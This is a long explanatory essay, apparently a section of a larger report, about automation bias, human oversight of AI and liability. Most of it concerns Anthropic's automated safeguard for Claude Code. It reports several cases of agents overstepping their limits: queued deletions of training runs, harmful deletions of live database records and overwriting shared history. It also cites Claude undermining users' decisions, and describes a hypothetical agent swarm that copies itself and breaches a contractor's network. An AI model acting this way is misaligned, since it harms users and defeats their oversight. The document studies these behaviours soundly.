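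*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which an automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

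The aid still improved the students' overall results. Those who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others. The aid itself was right 88 times, so the students did about as well as they would have by always obeying it. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

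In another study in the report, Skitka gave 70 students a written problem in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed it in the other, and told them how often each source was right. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. This is encouraging because designers can put the contrary evidence next to the computer's recommendation.

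In an experiment with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction changed the number of errors. Teaching the students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure, so more instruction in it would probably not have helped.

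### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran a medical version of the test. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

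| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. Nobody's treatment depended on the ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. The table also compares good suggestions with bad ones, so help from the good ones may explain part of the gap.

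Later experiments found the same weakness, with some differences. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without software. When the software wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%, but each group gave only 30 of these ratings with the software and 30 without.

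A missing alert can mislead people too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers the software failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the software. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI could consult a language model about six cases. Doctors who were given answers with planted errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who were given the model's normal answers. Since all the doctors had taken the training, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped.

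People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored a median of 76% on difficult cases. Those who could not consult it scored a median of 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

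Sánchez suggests that much depends on how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation. If it is right, better screens won't solve the problem for tool AI, because advice is most valuable when users could not have worked out the answer themselves, which is also when they are least able to judge it.

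### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on software may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was active on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

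Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who doubted that the software alone was responsible. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled in the later period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before, although there were too few to rule out a small decline.

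A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the before and after results in either group. However, some inexperienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

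The doctors in the Polish study were still using the software on other days, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but it is less reassuring about supervision, because a doctor who supervises software is still using it, as the Polish doctors were. Neither study covers doctors who learn the job with the software from their first day and never develop the unaided skill.

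### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most actions that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for the work ahead.

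A 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. As with the loan officer and her score, careful and careless approval look the same until something is wrong. To test for the difference, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect beyond the test.

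Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused dangerous commands. An automated check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

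The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Adding the human reviewer would have raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

People find it hard to keep looking for rare dangers. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Careful review also takes time. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and reading each properly takes 30 seconds. She would spend 50 minutes a day reading them, or more than eight hours for each dangerous command. According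 to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that interrupts less is worth more to customers. The company reports that business users who adopted the automated mode submitted about 25% more code changes. It also designed the check, chose the comparison and published the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk.

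Anthropic also looked at real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted records in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in the automated mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, since users had chosen their own modes and an AI model graded the harm.

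On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated mode the default for individual subscribers and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a check lets routine actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. In one case at Anthropic, the agent had queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training runs on hundreds of chips, and the check flagged the commands before they ran. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

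The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The check therefore has to judge what the user wants as well as look for dangerous commands, and on the instrumentalist view that judgement belongs to people.

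Before August, the developer formally approved each command, but the testers' behavior suggests that the agent usually made the decision. The new default replaces a weak safeguard with a stronger one and openly delegates the decision to the agent. But unless she changes the setting back, a careful developer also loses a point at which she would have checked the command.

### Who gets the blame

Developers who approve a bad command usually harm their own project. A reviewer in a company or hospital also has to think about how others will judge her. The computer scientist Allan Tucker told the Science Media Centre that doctors may feel safer agreeing with an AI system because they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong. A doctor who wrongly agrees can at least point to the system's recommendation. Reviewers in this position may stop refusing even when they have the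 time and skill to do so.

Agreeing with an automated system may not protect its human operator from blame after a disaster. "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, but years of automated flying had given them hardly any practice at this and left them poorly prepared.

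Blame was divided in a similar way in a later case. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for not guarding against the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

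The safety driver and the pilots bore some blame. But if a company can put a person in front of a machine, give her a task that people are known to do badly, and let her take the blame, it has little reason to improve the arrangement. Bryson and other instrumentalists want to hold owners responsible for their machines, but a human in the loop can undermine that by giving owners someone else to blame.

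### When a score counts as a decision

Under European law, a credit score can itself count as a decision, even if a bank employee signs off at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that this is so under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, when the lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

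Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender. The agency needs the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, or a law that permits it.

The court's condition is a sensible test for a de facto decision-maker because it depends on how the score affects the outcome. But the judgment does not define "strongly", and a lender that nearly always agrees with the score may still be reviewing every file. Where the processing rests on consent or a contract, Article 22's main remedy is to let the applicant demand human review, but the reviewer may also defer to the score. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant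 data, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

The European Commission later proposed weakening Article 22 in a package of changes to digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states' first draft compromise left out the change to Article 22.

Many governments have rules requiring human review, including the EU, whose AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking expected of them. He also argued that by promising human checks, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems and to blame front-line reviewers when things go wrong.

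Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then examine that case before the agency could begin. This resembles the rule that keeps two pilots in airliners. Even a poor reviewer catches something, and 13.6% is better than nothing if the alternative is the same system with no check. But that doesn't justify poor review if the agency got permission to use the system because it promised a reviewer.

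### Fewer reviews in better places

The failures so far come mostly from asking people to check nearly everything. Results are better when people check less often and at well-chosen moments. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software sent mainly high-risk images to a second radiologist. Sánchez reports that this arrangement required far fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every image. The trial is the strongest evidence of this kind because it was large and randomized. But the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from better choices about which images got a second reading. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

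A bank could apply the same idea. Suppose a loan officer has 2,000 minutes a week to review 1,000 proposed refusals, of which 20 are wrong. If she reviews them all, she has two minutes for each and might catch two of the wrong ones. If the bank instead gives her only the 100 most doubtful files, and these include 15 of the wrong refusals, she has 20 minutes for each and might catch nine. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the bank picks the files. The other 900 applicants get no human decision, so whoever designs the selection has a lot of power over them.

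Anthropic's users may have rejected so many plans for a similar reason. A plan describes the work in terms of the developer's goals, so she can judge it without decoding a command, and she sees it before the agent has done anything. But a developer may reject a plan simply because she dislikes the approach or has changed her mind. Anthropic did not report planting dangerous plans to test whether users would notice them, so the 39% shows that users were paying attention but not that they would have caught a serious error.

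People also check an AI's answer better when they have to think before they see it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 participants to test several ways of making people do this, such as asking them to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they got the suggestion with an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which may be why few companies use those designs.

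Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often and to measure how many they miss. A bank could likewise put a few deliberately wrong scores into its loan officers' files each month, and correct them before any applicant was affected. If the officers signed most of the resulting refusals, the bank would know that they were following the score instead of judging the applications themselves.

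## How much authority people give AI agents in practice

A developer can give a programming agent more authority in three ways. She can let it work on her website's login page for an hour instead of checking on it every minute. She can let it run commands without her approval. Or she can let it decide whether the site needs a login page. The first two reduce her supervision, but only the third gives the agent influence over the aims of the work. Most of the published data concern running time and approvals, which are easier to measure than influence over aims.

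### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the public interface it sees only separate tool calls, such as running a piece of code or sending a message, and can't reliably link them into sessions.

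The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions may have changed as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

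The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already work more independently than people let them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic accepts that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how hard a task is, and a model might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes. The Decoder observes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them, but all three companies sell agents.

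An agent's running time is only a rough guide to its authority. A faster model finishes the same job sooner with just as much authority. An agent that spends 40 minutes running tests its user specified has less discretion than one that takes ten seconds to delete a folder it considers unnecessary.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance, which leaves little to interrupt, to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

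That would be a move from what Drexler calls participation to monitoring, but many interruptions have little to do with monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

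The figures also compare different people. Everyone in the sample had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was using Claude Code several times a day. Developers who dislike delegating would probably have used it less, which could account for part of the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic also says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Later figures will be even harder to interpret, because users haven't had to choose the automated mode since it became the default in August 2026.

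Sometimes the agent itself hands control back to the user. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. This helps only when the agent recognises the need to ask. The travel agent that booked the nine-hour wait in Frankfurt would not have stopped to check, because it had not identified any problem with the plan.

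Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People checked less once Claude made fewer mistakes, as you would expect from the reviewer's arithmetic in the insurance example.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its public interface. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

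Here "human in the loop" means that a person was involved in some way, even if they didn't have to approve the action. The 73% is also an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

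People were less involved in complex tasks, which leave an agent more choices. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

At a rate of 0.8%, any one call is unlikely to be irreversible, but an agent that makes 500 calls a day would average four irreversible actions daily. Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest groups of calls were probably security tests.

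Sampling calls also gives more weight to jobs that need many of them, like repeated edits to files, so the figures don't show that half of all agents work in software. They cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Programming may be a poor guide to other fields, because code can be run to see whether it works and most other work, such as a legal opinion, can't be tested that way.

### Companies that want approval back

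Large companies have been adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), the users who automated the most with Claude expected AI to handle a larger share of their work within a year.

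Some companies became more cautious about what agents may do unchecked. The technology publication VentureBeat asked whether agents were allowed to change production systems, the ones that customers and staff rely on, with automated tests as the only check. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this figure had fallen to 56% by August. The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

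VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and the two months had separate groups of respondents, so differences between the groups might explain the fall of 19 percentage points. A larger share of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but that difference doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also dropped among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. Only 140 people answered in August, and about 118 of them worked for organisations with autonomous agents. If those 118 had been a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point drop between two random samples of that size.

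The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, for particular low-risk agents or tasks, and 24% who were building towards doing so. Companies rarely rebuild their release procedures in a month, so if the change was real, it was probably largely a change in their plans. They had reasons to reconsider, since 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release had, within the previous year, seen at least one system pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

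The evidence for a second apparent retreat looks weaker on inspection. In *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, Blake (2026) cites a survey of technology companies by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. The share of companies that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone reportedly jumped from 22% to 67% in one quarter. But KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) had already put the share at about two thirds in the spring. If all three figures are right, companies dropped most of these bans and restored them within half a year. More likely, the question or the mix of respondents changed. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) for the second quarter had only 100 respondents, but even in a sample that small, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

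Across all industries the change was modest, from 43% in the first quarter of 2026, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, to 49% in the third, as reported by KPMG. Meanwhile, the share of companies building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62% between the second and third quarters. Both trends can occur together, since a bank can let an agent sort its post but forbid it to refuse loans. In *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), KPMG's US technology industry leader, Chad Seiler, describes AI as moving "from a tool people use to a system companies run on".

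Companies have also moved human checks later in the work. KPMG's third-quarter survey (2025) found that the share of firms requiring human oversight of agents had risen from 45% to 61%. The share that had a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action had risen from 25% to 42%. In the survey for the first quarter of 2026, nearly 60% planned to have employees validate their agents' outputs, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

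Whether a final check amounts to a decision depends on when the reviewer will overrule the system. In the second-quarter technology survey, 51% of leaders said a conflict with laws or regulations would trigger an override, but only 29% said the same of a conflict with their own business judgement. At a company where reviewers don't overrule the system for conflicting with their judgement, they are mostly checking that the output breaks no rules.

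Other companies cut back on agents to save money. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that in KPMG's global survey, nearly half of business leaders had scaled back agents because the agents cost more than they were worth. This is consistent with Gwern's argument, since competition favours agents only where they are worth the money. Some of these companies could therefore expand their use of agents again as soon as agents become cheaper, even if nobody trusts them more.

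### Who chooses the aims

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence over aims. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

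This division of labour strongly supports the instrumentalist view, and the data on expertise support it too. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert even if she had never programmed. A long run of unsupervised actions may therefore mean that the user gave clear instructions. It may also mean that she left the planning to Claude, which took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. We can't tell which happened from the number of actions alone.

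Claude's 30% of planning decisions is a substantial share, and the study counts all decisions equally, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. When a user picks one of three approaches Claude offers, she is choosing from a list Claude wrote, as with Drexler's menu of options. A seven-month average also can't show whether people's share of decisions is shrinking. The study leaves out non-interactive use (such as agents that a script starts overnight), which Anthropic says is a substantial part of all activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there.

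Anthropic (2026) also let three outside groups analyse its usage data from April and May 2026 and publish their findings, even inconvenient ones. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it. The three-quarters figure is close to the 70% from Claude Code, but the two are less independent than they look because the Stanford researchers never read the conversations, to protect privacy. Claude answered their questions about each one, and the researchers saw only the totals.

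Neither study could detect reverse adaptation. Between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. People may have been doing work they had always wanted to do, or they may have started wanting reports because Claude could produce them. The data fit both explanations because they don't show what people were trying to achieve before they had the agent.

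The closest evidence on users' own judgement comes from chat conversations. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million of them and found that Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions in rare but measurable cases, according to The Decoder. Those users at first rated the conversations positively, so a company relying on customer ratings would have missed the problem.

### When the work is AI research

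The choice of aims matters a great deal in AI research because the research produces the next AI system. Anthropic has handed most of its programming to Claude. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

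Research has sped up far less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of its AI research. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but Amdahl's law would lead to a gap like this even if all the code were useful, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

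Claude is beginning to take over some of that work too. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a stronger claim than the one about code, because whoever leads a project makes many of its planning decisions. But the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a system can lead a project without having chosen it.

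Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared the next steps Claude proposed with those human researchers had taken at difficult points. Claude's proposals beat the researchers' choices 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* adds that Claude was shown each session as it stood before the researcher took a wrong turn. Because the human choices were already known to be poor, the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher, and the improvement over five months is more informative.

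Anthropic cautioned at the time that Claude had not yet shown the research taste to choose the most important problems. We can't tell from the share of code or the 26% whether that has changed. The company could learn more by recording which projects Claude proposes, how often researchers reject them, and how often researchers pursue something Claude advised against.

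## Whether law and agreement can keep decisions with people

A rule that binds every company can remove the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. Congress took this approach with steamboats when it required every owner to fit safety valves. For such a rule to work, someone has to be able to tell when a competitor breaks it. It also helps if companies lose little by obeying, but AI agents are useful enough that companies could lose a great deal by doing without them.

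### Technologies that people left alone

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in a 2022 essay that people in AI had dismissed the idea of slowing down without thinking hard about it. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, highlights her complaint that the same people who plan to build something like a god give up on slowing AI because coordinating people seems hard. One of her examples is human genetic modification, which hardly anyone pursues even though it might make a country more competitive. Governments reached that position largely without coordinating. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

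In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have often delayed, abandoned or never built promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. He had a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. Such a list can easily include technologies that people gave up because they were unprofitable, which took no restraint. Carmakers, for example, abandoned early electric cars mainly because petrol engines outperformed the batteries.

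In the mid-1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could destroy eyesight, and a Chinese company was advertising another at arms fairs. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its project. More than 100 states have since joined the ban. It provides for no inspections, but no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale. Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier and could still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs.

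The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30 years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's nuclear missiles, because each feared that the other would answer a defence with more missiles. The treaty had only two parties, and they could check on each other by satellite because missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. But after the Cold War, American leaders worried more about a few missiles from a country like North Korea, and less about how Moscow would respond. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw.

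Good verification exposed cheating but couldn't keep a party in a treaty once it had decided it would gain by leaving. The laser ban survived with many parties and no inspections because its parties had so little to gain by breaking it. Verification matters most when cheating would bring a large gain and can be hidden. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

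AI agents combine some of the worst features of these cases. Their users would give up a lot by doing without them, and a government can't use satellite photographs to check a software setting. It is more encouraging that only a few companies in the United States and China can build the most capable models.

### Article 14

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. The rule applies to systems the Act calls high-risk, which include those used to assess creditworthiness, sift job applications or help decide asylum claims. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with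 the necessary competence, training and authority.

This would let the bank's loan officer overrule the score, which Australia's aged-care assessors could not do, but it would not require her to look at each file or give her time to do so. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiments, teaching students about this bias removed only some of their errors. The rule for face recognition is stricter, requiring at least two competent people to check a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police where the check is considered disproportionate.

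These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but it also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. The delay shows that legislators too can feel competitive pressure, even when their rule would bind every company in their market, though it doesn't prove that competition will always weaken such rules.

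The EU AI Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for rather than by how independently they act. A simple formula that ranks asylum claims can be high-risk, while an agent that buys flights on its own usually isn't. This approach is better than a rule about agents at covering systems that make decisions in practice but not formally, but it leaves most ordinary delegation outside the high-risk rules.

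### Liability for what agents do

Courts have had little trouble with simple cases. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026 a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will not have to show that its maker was careless. The rules apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, and do not cover purely financial losses such as an overpriced flight.

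Harder cases involve many agents at once. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to probe the router. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network or whom it was working for.

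Arbel and his co-authors say the law must be able to trace each action to a responsible human and tell agents apart so it can penalise the right one. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the harm to the company and its owners. The AI managers would have a reason to avoid harm because damages would use up money and computing power they needed for their goals.

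This might make agents safer, but it would give up on having people make the decisions and keep them only as owners. Bryson's worry about liability shields also applies. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so owners who understood little about their A-corp might escape liability. A requirement to hold enough money or insurance to pay for likely damage would help.

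Liability keeps decisions with people only while human review saves more money than it costs. Even an insurer that pays for all its mistakes may dismiss its reviewers once the machine has improved enough. This may be good for customers. But a society that wants a person to decide for other reasons, such as a belief that defendants should face a human judge, needs a rule that requires it.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

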